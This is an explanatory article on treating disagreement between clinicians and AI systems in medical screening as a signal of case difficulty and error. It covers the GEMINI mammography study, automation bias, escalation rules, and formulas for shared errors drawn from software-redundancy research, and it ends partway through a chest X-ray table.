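# Human-AI disagreement as a signal of case difficulty and likely error

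## Independent judgments, disagreement and escalation

Human-AI disagreement occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system judge the same case and reach different answers. A radiologist may call a scan normal while an image-reading program marks it as suspicious, or a doctor and a language model may read the same notes and name different illnesses. At least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement is visible well before a biopsy or the course of the illness shows the correct answer. Some screening services have therefore tried using disagreement to select cases for another look.

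In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, had a routine mammogram. Two people read her images, as is standard in the UK screening programme, and saw no reason to call her back. An AI tool named Mia read the images separately and flagged them. The clinic then recalled her, and the consultant found a small grade 2 tumour. Cook tells the story in the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

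She had taken part in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in NHS Grampian's breast-screening service. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) explain that neither the human readers nor the arbiters who settled their disagreements could see the AI's result during the routine reading. Staff saw it only for the 1,345 women whom the AI recommended recalling and the routine reading did not. Further reviewers looked at all 1,345 scans and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Arbiters had already reviewed four of those 11 cases without the AI's result and decided not to recall the women.

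### What counts as a disagreement

Medical papers usually call a disagreement a discordance. In a study reported in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia silently alongside the human readers in South Birmingham for eight months, then reviewed the "concordant" and "discordant" cases. A yes/no question allows two kinds of discordance. Cook's was a positive discordant case, meaning that the AI flagged it and the human reading was negative. In the other kind, the person flags something that the AI clears.

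An AI's yes or no normally comes from a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as a yes. Mia's vendor had fixed four cut-offs in advance, and GEMINI used the second strictest for its live review. When de Vries and colleagues simulated the strictest one for the same women, readers and software, the extra reading fell from 6% to 4% of the routine workload, but one of the 11 cancers would have gone unflagged. A disagreement rate therefore means little without the cut-off, and two hospitals with the same AI and equally good radiologists can report quite different rates if their cut-offs differ.

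Graded scores need a rule for how far apart two answers must be to count as a disagreement. Radiologists grade breast images on the BI-RADS scale, where higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, groups the grades by what a doctor would do next: 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is a grey zone, and 4 and 5 are malignant. The study used these groups to mark the trainees' answers right or wrong, but they work just as well for comparing a person with an AI. Grades of 4 and 5 would then count as a match and grades of 2 and 3 as a disagreement, although both pairs are one step apart.

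With open-ended answers the matching rule can move the result even further. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary-care visits in which an AI produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The clinician's own diagnosis stood somewhere on the list in 84.2% of visits and matched the top entry in 60.9%. Depending on which of these counts as agreement, the two disagreed in about 16% of visits or about 39%. (The clinicians could see the list as they decided, so even the higher figure probably understates how often they would have differed on their own.)

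Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, or whether an unexpected one is acceptable. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 physicians to work through written cases and list up to three candidate diagnoses, with the findings for and against each. Only the final diagnosis had a correct answer fixed in advance. Physician graders scored everything else using a rubric with sample answers and their own judgment of what was plausible, and they reconciled any scores that differed by more than two points out of 19.

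### Reference standards, triggers and tie-breakers

When a human and an AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. To find out, one needs a reference standard, the answer that a study or hospital treats as correct, such as a biopsy result or a later outcome. Judged against that standard, exactly one of them is wrong on a yes/no question, but both can be wrong when answers are graded or open-ended.

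Reference standards are often incomplete. In GEMINI, a biopsy or an operation could confirm cancer in the women whom the reviewers recalled, but the reviewers cleared the other 1,290 flagged scans without further tests. In just over half of these, they found no notable change since the woman's previous mammogram, and in a further 30% the area that the AI had marked showed benign features. These reasons are sensible, but they are still human judgments about a disagreement between a human and an AI. Some of the 1,290 women may have had a cancer that the reviewers also missed. Finding out would require following the women for three years and counting the cancers that appear between screening rounds, and de Vries and colleagues did not yet have that follow-up.

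Escalation means sending a case to a further reviewer or for a further test before the decision becomes final. The trigger is the rule that decides which cases to escalate. GEMINI's live trigger was one-sided: it sent a scan for further review when the AI flagged it for recall and the human readers did not. Women whom only the human readers wanted to recall came back for tests as usual. A service could instead escalate disagreements in both directions, or ignore disagreement and use a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. A tie-breaker is a second person who reviews the case and decides between the first person and the AI.

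### Why the person has to answer first

Using disagreement as a signal requires two separate answers to compare. A person who has already seen the AI's answer may adopt it. If they adopt a wrong answer, there is no disagreement left to detect, and any trigger based on disagreement will miss the case.

How easily this happens depends on the AI's role in screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes an AI that replaces one of two independent readers, one that sorts scans into risk categories beforehand, and one that assists the radiologist before the decision. The assisting AI interacts with the radiologist most. Sorting can also affect the radiologist's judgment, since a radiologist reading a batch with more cancers than usual may unknowingly start to flag more or fewer scans.

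Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions show how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures do not carry over to a working clinic, because the AI was simulated and the experimenters chose how many suggestions were wrong.

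A smaller study of brain-vessel scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a milder effect on experts, though it had only nine readers in all. False alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Experience seems to protect readers from being misled by the AI, but the degree of protection differs considerably between the two experiments.

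People who see an AI's numerical estimate tend to move their own part of the way towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this shift in pathologists, on a scale where 0 means no shift and 1 means full adoption of the AI's estimate. The average was 0.51, and the shift was larger under time pressure. Suppose a pathologist would have said 20, sees an AI estimate of 60 and ends up near 40. An escalation trigger set at a gap of 30 points would have caught the original gap of 40 but will miss the remaining gap of about 20.

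If the person answers before seeing the AI's answer, the AI can't lead them into its errors, but both can still make the same error, such as overlooking a faint tumour.

### Lung-clot scans read with the AI in view

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides a long record of disagreement in everyday hospital work where radiologists did see the AI's result. It covers 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at one American hospital system. The hospitals introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and 62,915 of the scans date from after its arrival. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert in the reading software, with a heat map over the suspicious spot. The study compares the AI's prediction with the diagnosis in the radiologist's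 written report.

Overall, the radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans, but most scans show no clot, and agreement on those is easy. When the AI flagged a scan, radiologists rejected 15.9% of the findings. This rate fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, then roughly levelled off. Disagreement in the other direction, where the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, stayed at 2–3% throughout.

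Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations and cannot choose between them. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the AI's alerts were usually right, in which case the drop in disagreement is good news because most of the lost disagreements were human errors. Or they may have come to defer to the AI, so that its false alarms now enter the report without challenge. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have made them disagree less often. The difference between learning and deference is crucial for escalation, but the disagreement rate is the same in both cases. If disagreements were sent to a reviewer, the reviewer would have received 300 of every 1,000 flagged scans in the first year and 120 in the second. A blind second reading of a sample of the scans would help to separate learning from deference.

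Follow-up scans provide only limited evidence about which initial reading was correct. Of 35,896 patients, only 3.8% had another scan within 30 days, presumably those whose doctors were still worried. Where the radiologist had initially rejected the AI's finding, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was a clot in 30.8% of these later scans and that there was none in 65.4%. A scan taken weeks later also cannot show for certain whether the artery contained a clot on the first day.

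The radiologists also differed from one another, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, even after five years. Those who rarely looked at the AI's evidence image and those who looked at it most often both agreed with its flags about 81% of the time, compared with 91% for a group in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was checking it closely. If so, a mismatch may reflect a considered objection from one radiologist but only an ignored alert from another.

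### An experiment on who answers first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when people see an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from an AI built from eight neural networks. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight first recorded a provisional answer, then saw the results and could revise it.

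Participants who answered before seeing the AI's flags agreed less with the AI. They reported a flagged finding 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the group that saw the flags from the start. The AI flagged findings that scored 0.6 or more, and this cut-off also affected what participants reported. The group that saw the flags from the start reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. In the group that answered first, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

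The lower agreement had little to do with whether the AI was right. On findings where experts tend to agree, which makes the reference standard most reliable, participants who answered first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% in the other group. When the AI was right, they were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Both the gaps and the samples are small. The reference standard was a vote among 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed only weakly on these deliberately difficult images.

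Answering first thus did not improve the final diagnoses. The AI outperformed the participants on most measures, and those who saw its results early gained slightly from following it. Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who saw an AI's analysis before doing their own (85%) and those who saw it afterwards (82%), although those who saw it before did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The argument for recording a first answer is that it preserves the disagreement for someone else to examine. If nobody examines it, the hospital may be better off showing the AI's answer immediately.

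Neither the human nor the AI should see the other's answer before judging the case, at least when the AI is a language model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Agreement that arises because the AI saw the physician's answers is not evidence that either is right.

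### Leaving escalation to a rule

For every finding, participants in the veterinary experiment also marked whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion if they met the case at work. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's results from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The uncertainty around all four figures is wide, and some participants never asked for a second opinion. Fogliato and colleagues report that those who answered first also revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

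Having people answer before they see the AI's answer best preserves disagreements, but it may also make people less inclined to act on them, because people tend to stand by an answer they have committed to. Showing the AI's answer earlier doesn't solve the problem, because it can also suppress expressed doubt. In experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%.

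Even at 22%, the highest rate among the veterinary radiologists, nearly four out of five such disagreements would have gone without a second look. This is a good reason to make escalation automatic. The software stores the person's first answer, compares it with the AI's, and sends every case that meets the trigger to a reviewer, even if the person feels no doubt. GEMINI worked roughly this way, and all 1,345 of its positive discordant scans reached a reviewer. Fogliato and colleagues point to a similar rule in child welfare, where a hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a call about a child at high risk of removal from home.

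## Calculating error rates in cases of disagreement

Sending every disagreement to a reviewer takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the disagreements contain a good share of the errors. For yes/no questions, a hospital can calculate that share from three numbers: how often the human is wrong, how often the AI is wrong, and how often both are wrong about the same case.

### Formulas for yes/no answers

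Let *h* be the human's error rate, *a* the AI's error rate and *b* the share of cases on which both are wrong. The human alone is then wrong in *h* − *b* of cases, and the AI alone in *a* − *b*. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the disagreement rate *d* is:

*d* = (*h* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = *h* + *a* − 2*b*

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived the same relation for computer programs that sort phrases into categories such as "fruit". It holds equally for a radiologist and an AI. Four more quantities follow from it:

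- When the two disagree, the human is wrong in (*h* − *b*)/*d* of cases.
- When the two disagree, the AI is wrong in (*a* − *b*)/*d* of cases. This share and the human's add up to 1.
- When the two agree, both are wrong in *b*/(1 − *d*) of cases.
- The capture rate for human errors is (*h* − *b*)/*h*, or 1 − *b*/*h*.

The capture rate is the share of all errors that fall in escalated cases, which here are all the disagreements. These errors reach a reviewer, whose accuracy determines how many are corrected. For the AI's errors, the capture rate is 1 − *b*/*a*.

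The rate of shared errors, *b*, is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. A hospital can estimate *h* and *a* from separate samples, but to measure *b* directly it has to check the human's and the AI's answers to the same cases against a reference standard. If it knows *h*, *a* and *d* for the same kind of case, it can rearrange the first formula to get *b* = (*h* + *a* − *d*)/2.

The disagreement rate alone gives only a lower limit on error rates. If a doctor and an AI disagree on 18% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, so at least one of them must have an error rate of 9% or higher. Both error rates could be far higher, because shared errors do not show up as disagreements.

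### Three examples with 1,000 cases

Errors are unrelated if the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the human is. Then *b* is *h* × *a*. If both are 90% accurate, each gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The AI is wrong on a tenth of the 100 cases the human gets wrong, so they share 10 errors, and each makes 90 errors that the other doesn't.

The table compares this pair with two others. In one, the AI is more accurate than the human and their errors are still unrelated. In the other, both are 90% accurate but they share 50 errors. Some counts are fractions because they are averages over many batches of 1,000 cases.

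| | Both 90% accurate, unrelated errors | Human 85%, AI 95%, unrelated errors | Both 90% accurate, 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 807.5 | 850 |
| Only the human wrong | 90 | 142.5 | 50 |
| Only the AI wrong | 90 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 185 | 100 |
| Human wrong when they disagree | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| AI wrong when they disagree | 50% | 23% | 50% |
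| Both wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Capture rate for human errors | 90% | 95% | 50% |

If the human's and the AI's errors are unrelated, disagreement catches a share of the human's errors equal to the AI's accuracy, because the AI is right in that share of the cases the human gets wrong. If they share 50 errors, half of the human's errors never reach a reviewer. The reviewer's workload also falls from 180 cases to 100, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

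Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), lets us check how realistic 50 shared errors are by comparing this example with experiments. It starts from how often two judges are either both right or both wrong, subtracts the rate that their accuracies would produce by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. The result, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when both judges fail on exactly the same cases. Two judges who are each 90% accurate would be both right or both wrong on 82% of cases by chance. With 50 shared errors the rate is 90%, which is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44.

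*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa is also the share of answers one judge would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap. An AI that shares 50 errors with the human therefore has the same overlap as one that copies the human's answer on 44% of cases and judges the rest separately.

*LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and AI models on a test of recognizing unfamiliar kinds of images. For two judges with 90% accuracy, these values correspond to about 24 and 51 shared errors per 1,000 cases, and to capture rates of about 77% and 50%. The example with 50 shared errors is therefore just inside the pessimistic end of this range. Geirhos and colleagues had found kappas close to zero for older image-recognition networks on two of their tests, so the overlap can vary a lot with the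 images and the model, and it may be different again for doctors reading scans.

### How much of the rise in error is automatic

In the first example, the human is wrong on 10% of all cases and on 50% of the disagreements. This fivefold rise follows from the definitions. Exactly one party is wrong in every yes/no disagreement, so the average of their two error rates there is always 50%. If both are equally accurate, each is wrong in half of the disagreements, whether they share 10 errors or 50. A study has to measure how the errors in disagreements are split between the human and the AI, and how many errors remain among the agreements.

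The human's own error rate is nearly always higher in disagreements than overall. This is guaranteed if the human's and the AI's errors are unrelated and the AI does better than a coin toss. The difference can disappear if the AI is less accurate than the human and repeats most of the human's errors. Suppose the human makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the AI makes 150, including 45 of the human's 50. They disagree on 110 cases, and the human is wrong in only 5 of them, or 4.5%, compared with 5.1% of the cases where they agree. Sending the disagreements to a reviewer would catch slightly fewer of the human's errors, on average, than sending 110 cases picked at random.

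When a human and an AI disagree, the less accurate of the two is always wrong more often. If *h* is the number of human errors, *a* the number of AI errors and *b* the number of errors they share, the difference between human-only and AI-only errors is (*h* − *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = *h* − *a*. Shared errors don't affect this difference, but they reduce the number of disagreements, so the less accurate party is wrong in a larger share of them. If the human is 85% accurate, the AI is 95% accurate and their errors are independent, the human is wrong in 77% of disagreements. If the same pair shares 40 errors per 1,000 cases, they disagree in only 120 cases, and the human is wrong in 110 of them, or 92%.

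A hospital that always adopted the more accurate party's answer when the two differed would have the same error rate as that party, and would repeat its errors even in cases the other party got right. The more accurate party is also less reliable in disagreements than its overall record suggests. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten sets of human and AI decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time overall but only about 62% of the time when it and a person disagreed.

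A more accurate AI guarantees a minimum capture rate. The two cannot share more errors than the AI makes, so at least 1 − *a*/*h* of the human's errors must show up as disagreements. With a 15% error rate for the human and 5% for the AI, that is two-thirds, however closely their errors are related. An AI that errs at least as often as the human gives no such guarantee, because it could repeat every one of the human's mistakes. The guarantee also applies only if the human answers before seeing the AI's answer, as they did when the hospital measured *h*.

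### Why a high agreement rate can be bad news

Much of any agreement rate reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two judges who are each 95% accurate and make unrelated errors agree on 90.5% of cases. A vendor who reports 90% agreement between an AI and expert doctors may therefore have shown only that both are usually right.

If the judges' accuracies stay the same, any additional agreement comes from shared errors, because every extra shared error removes two disagreements. If the same two judges agreed on 97.5% of cases instead, they would share 37.5 errors in every 1,000 cases, up from 2.5, and the error rate among their agreements would rise from 0.3% to 3.8%. Agreement can also increase because one judge has become more accurate. The hospital has to check a sample of the agreements to find out which has happened.

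Platanios and colleagues show how to estimate the error rates of three judges from how often they agree, without a reference standard, provided that their errors are unrelated and each does better than chance. Suppose a screening service has two human readers and an AI, each 90% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, every pair agrees on 82% of cases, and the method correctly estimates each judge's error rate at 10%. If every pair instead shares half of its errors, every pair agrees on 90% of cases, and the method estimates the error rate at about 5%.

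Platanios and colleagues recognise that errors are usually related in practice, so they offer a second version of the method that searches for the least related errors consistent with the observed agreement. In this example, unrelated errors at a rate of 5% fit the observed agreement perfectly, so the second version would also estimate the readers' error rate at 5%, half the true rate.

### Questions with more than two possible answers

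When a doctor and an AI each name an illness, both can be wrong and still disagree. Only cases where they give the same wrong answer count as shared errors, and their proportion of all cases, *s*, replaces *b* in most of the formulas. The human is wrong in (*h* − *s*)/*d* of disagreements and the AI in (*a* − *s*)/*d*. Both are wrong in *s*/(1 − *d*) of agreements, and the capture rate for human errors is 1 − *s*/*h*. The disagreement rate, *d*, becomes *h* + *a* − *b* − *s*, where *b* still covers every case where both are wrong.

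The rates change if the pair that are each 90% accurate and both wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases are answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If they pick among the wrong options at random, they will choose the same one about a third of the time, or in about 17 of the 50 cases. The other 33 become disagreements, bringing the total to 133. Each party is wrong in 62.5% of these, and the two shares add up to more than 100% because both are wrong in a quarter of them. The capture rate rises from 50% to 83%, and the error rate among agreements falls from 5.6% to 1.9%.

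Wrong answers are rarely so evenly spread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two AI models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, on questions where this would happen one third of the time by chance. One pair of closely related models did so 97% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds that one third can be the wrong baseline, because models favour options in certain positions. Both papers compare models with each other, and the wrong answers of a doctor and an AI may well match less often. If they matched 97% of the time, almost all the benefit of having more options would disappear.

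*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that when the same question is answered repeatedly, high agreement can be wrong only if most of the responses give the same wrong answer. Adding options to a form therefore helps little if one of them is a tempting mistake, such as a common illness that closely resembles the rare one the patient has.

Published accuracy figures often don't show how often the humans and the model gave the same wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared the language model GPT-5-mini with members of the public on eight sets of questions, many with more than two possible answers. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. On 8.9%, the majority was right and the model was wrong, so both were wrong on about 22%. If they always gave the same wrong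 answer on those questions, they disagreed on 37% of all questions, and the model was wrong in 24% of those disagreements. If they always gave different wrong answers, they disagreed on 59%, and the model was wrong in 53% of those disagreements. A reviewer would have good reason to rely on the model's answer in the first case but little in the second.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

So far, a missed tumour and a false alarm have each counted as one error. In screening, however, they have very different consequences, and healthy people vastly outnumber those with the disease. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) expresses a judge's overall error rate as the average of its error rates on positive and negative cases, weighted by how common each kind is. When a disease is rare, the overall rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often the judge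 raises false alarms on healthy people.

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 100 of them have cancer. The human and the AI each detect 80 of the cancers, and each raises a false alarm for 5% of the 9,900 healthy women. Their errors are independent within each group. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) shows that this information is enough to calculate how often each combination of answers will occur.

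The human misses 20 cancers, and the AI flags 16 of them. The AI also flags about 470 healthy women whom the human cleared, so 97% of its 486 AI-only flags are wrong. Even so, about 1 in 30 of the women flagged only by the AI has cancer, compared with about 1 in 2,200 of those whom both cleared. The yield can be even lower in practice, as in GEMINI, where about 1 in 120 AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis.

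The human-only flags in the example also consist of 16 cancers and about 470 false alarms. Across all disagreements, each party is wrong half the time, as the formulas require for two equally accurate judges. But this average doesn't help a reviewer assess a particular disputed scan, because whichever party flagged the scan is wrong 97% of the time.

The overall capture rate is misleading too. Of the human's 515 errors in the example, 495 are false alarms and 20 are missed cancers. Disagreement flags 94% of all the errors but only 80% of the missed cancers, so a screening service that reported only the overall rate would overstate how well disagreement finds the errors it cares about most.

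Shared errors should also be estimated separately for positive and negative cases. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) criticises Platanios and colleagues for multiplying overall error rates to calculate how often two judges with unrelated errors are both wrong. The objection matters most when one kind of case is much harder than the other. Suppose 10% of cases are positive, and both judges miss 40% of the positives but raise false alarms on 2% of the negatives. Multiplying their overall error rates predicts about 3 shared errors in 1,000 cases. Calculating positives and negatives separately gives about 16, nearly all of them missed positives.

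The AI's cut-off also changes these numbers. If a lower cut-off let the AI detect 90 of the 100 cancers but doubled its false alarms to 10% of healthy women, the AI-only flags would contain 18 of the 20 cancers the human missed and about 940 healthy women. Flagging the two extra cancers would require about 470 extra reviews. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a cut-off of zero, at which the AI flags everything. Every scan the human cleared would then be a disagreement, so the capture rate for missed cancers would be 100%, but the service would have to review 9,425 scans. A capture rate is therefore informative only alongside the review budget, which is the number of cases the service can escalate.

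## Case difficulty and errors that both make

A radiologist and an AI working independently can both miss a tumour because it is faint. When they disagree, the case may be hard in this way, or one of them may have slipped on an easy one. Almost any competent second reader can correct a slip, but a hard case may need new evidence, such as another scan or a biopsy.

### A model from software engineering

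Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable. They had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions together and used the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions' errors are unrelated. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the errors are usually related, even when the teams never communicate.

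In their model, each input *x* has a probability *t*(*x*) that a randomly chosen program gets it wrong. Because the teams work separately, two programs both fail on that input with probability *t*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

E[*t*] is the average error rate, and its square is how often two programs would both fail if their errors were unrelated. The variance, Var(*t*), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard; otherwise, the two programs share more errors than chance would produce.

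Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Somebody picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Both land tails in 26% of trials, the average of 16% and 36%. If their results were independent, the figure would be 25%, because each coin lands tails half the time overall. It is higher because both coins depend on the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

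Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical set of programs that fail on 2 in 10,000 inputs on average, with difficulty concentrated in about 1% of inputs. They calculated that if errors were unrelated, five programs voting together would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When they accounted for the difficult inputs, they found that it would take seventeen programs to achieve that failure rate.

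*Modelling software design diversity* reviews an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that supports the idea that working separately isn't enough to make errors unrelated. They ran 27 separately written programs on a million test inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than unrelated errors would produce. Groups of three programs that decided by majority were about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, but some groups did considerably worse than some single programs. A second judge can therefore help on average but add little in a particular pairing.

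The same caution applies to a radiologist and an AI. An image-reading AI typically gives the same answer each time it reads the same scan, so it is either right or wrong on that scan. Its *t*(*x*) therefore has to be an average over similar scans, or over the AIs that a hospital might have bought. The formula then gives the expected number of shared errors for a typical pair, so a hospital still has to measure how many errors its own pair shares.

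### How much a disagreement reveals about difficulty

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and that each judge has a 2% chance of error on an easy case and a 42% chance on a hard one. Each judge is then wrong on 10% of cases overall. The square of this average is 1% and the variance in the chance of error across cases is 2.56%, so both judges are wrong on 3.56% of cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

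| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Both right | 768.3 | 67.3 | 835.6 |
| Disagreements | 31.4 | 97.4 | 128.8 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| Both wrong when they agree | 0.04% | 34% | 4.1% |

A disagreement raises the chance that a case is hard from 20% to 76%, so it is good evidence of difficulty. In the other 24% of disagreements, one judge has made a mistake on an easy case.

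Agreement is much weaker evidence that a case is easy. The judges agree on 103 of the 200 hard cases, and about a third of those agreements are wrong. Overall, 4.1% of agreements are wrong, compared with the 1.2% expected if the judges' errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their errors overlap, is 0.28. That is in the middle of the range that *LAION-C* found between people and AI models, so differences in difficulty could explain an overlap of that size even if the AI had learned no human habits.

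Disagreement also misses the hardest cases. Two judges who are each independently wrong with probability *t* disagree with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), which peaks when *t* is 50%. Two judges therefore disagree 9.5% of the time about a tumour that 95% of judges miss, as often as they do about one that 5% miss. Adding judges doesn't help with such cases. Eckhardt and Lee show that when more than half of programs fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to outvote the correct answer.

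### When humans and AI find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. Applied to a human with error probability *t*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) and an AI with *t*<sub>A</sub>(*x*), their extension gives the rate of shared errors as:

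E[*t*<sub>H</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub>] = E[*t*<sub>H</sub>] × E[*t*<sub>A</sub>] + Cov(*t*<sub>H</sub>, *t*<sub>A</sub>)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both the human and the AI. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. This happens if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other, and the two then share fewer errors than they would by chance.

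Suppose that 600 of 1,000 cases are easy for both, 200 are hard only for the human and 200 are hard only for the AI, with the same 2% and 42% error rates as before. The human and the AI are each still wrong on 10% of cases, but they are both wrong on only 3.6 cases instead of 35.6, and only 0.4% of their agreements are wrong. This pattern also helps to resolve disagreements, because when the two disagree on a case that is hard only for the human, the human is wrong 97% of the time.

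Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this formula to a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. They considered only women with cancer, so every error was a missed cancer. They pointed out that a program especially good at finding the cancers radiologists miss could be very useful even if it does much worse on most others. Suppose radiologists miss 20 of 100 cancers. A program that finds 90 of the 100, including 12 of those 20, looks better in a test than one that finds 75, including 17 of the 20. But the second program would find five more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

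It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Strigini and colleagues doubted whether anyone could reliably estimate the covariance, and *Modelling software design diversity* states that there was no known way at the time to justify assuming a negative one in a real system. The *LAION-C* results suggest a positive covariance, as do the figures from Xu and colleagues. In the latter, GPT-5-mini and the public's majority answer were both wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were unrelated. Differences in difficulty among the eight sets of questions could explain part of the excess.

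### Neck scans that split two radiologists

If some cases are hard for both humans and AI, an AI should do worse on scans that two radiologists label differently. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes the data needed to check this. The study tested an AI that looks for recent neck fractures on 328 CT scans. Two radiologists labelled every scan separately, and a third settled their disagreements. None of them saw the AI's output.

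The two radiologists disagreed on 25 scans. The AI was right on 15 of these (60%) and on 284 of the other 303 (94%). The disputed scans made up less than 8% of the total but accounted for 10 of the AI's 29 errors and nearly half of the fractures it missed. All the fractures it missed were small (at most 10 mm long), and in most of them the bone was not displaced.

With only 25 disputed scans, the AI's true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%. The contrast is still what the difficulty model predicts. If difficulty didn't vary, the AI would have done about equally well on both groups. It did much worse where the radiologists differed, so at least some of their disagreements reflected the difficulty of the scans, not just slips. The study also excluded five scans on which the three radiologists reached no majority and three they could not classify, which were probably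 among the hardest.

The study cannot show errors that both of the first two radiologists made, because on scans where they agreed, their answer became the reference standard. If both missed a fracture that the AI found, the study would count the finding as one of the AI's 11 false alarms on those scans. If the AI missed it too, the study would count all three answers as correct.

### Chest X-rays and disagreement by finding

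Comparing humans with humans and AIs with AIs can help show where human-AI disagreement comes from. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected chest X-ray readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, and compared three AI models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, with each other and with the human readings. The overall disagreement rates were almost the same for human-human, AI-AI and human-AI pairs, but the rates for individual findings were very different.

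| Finding | Human-human | AI-human | AI-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
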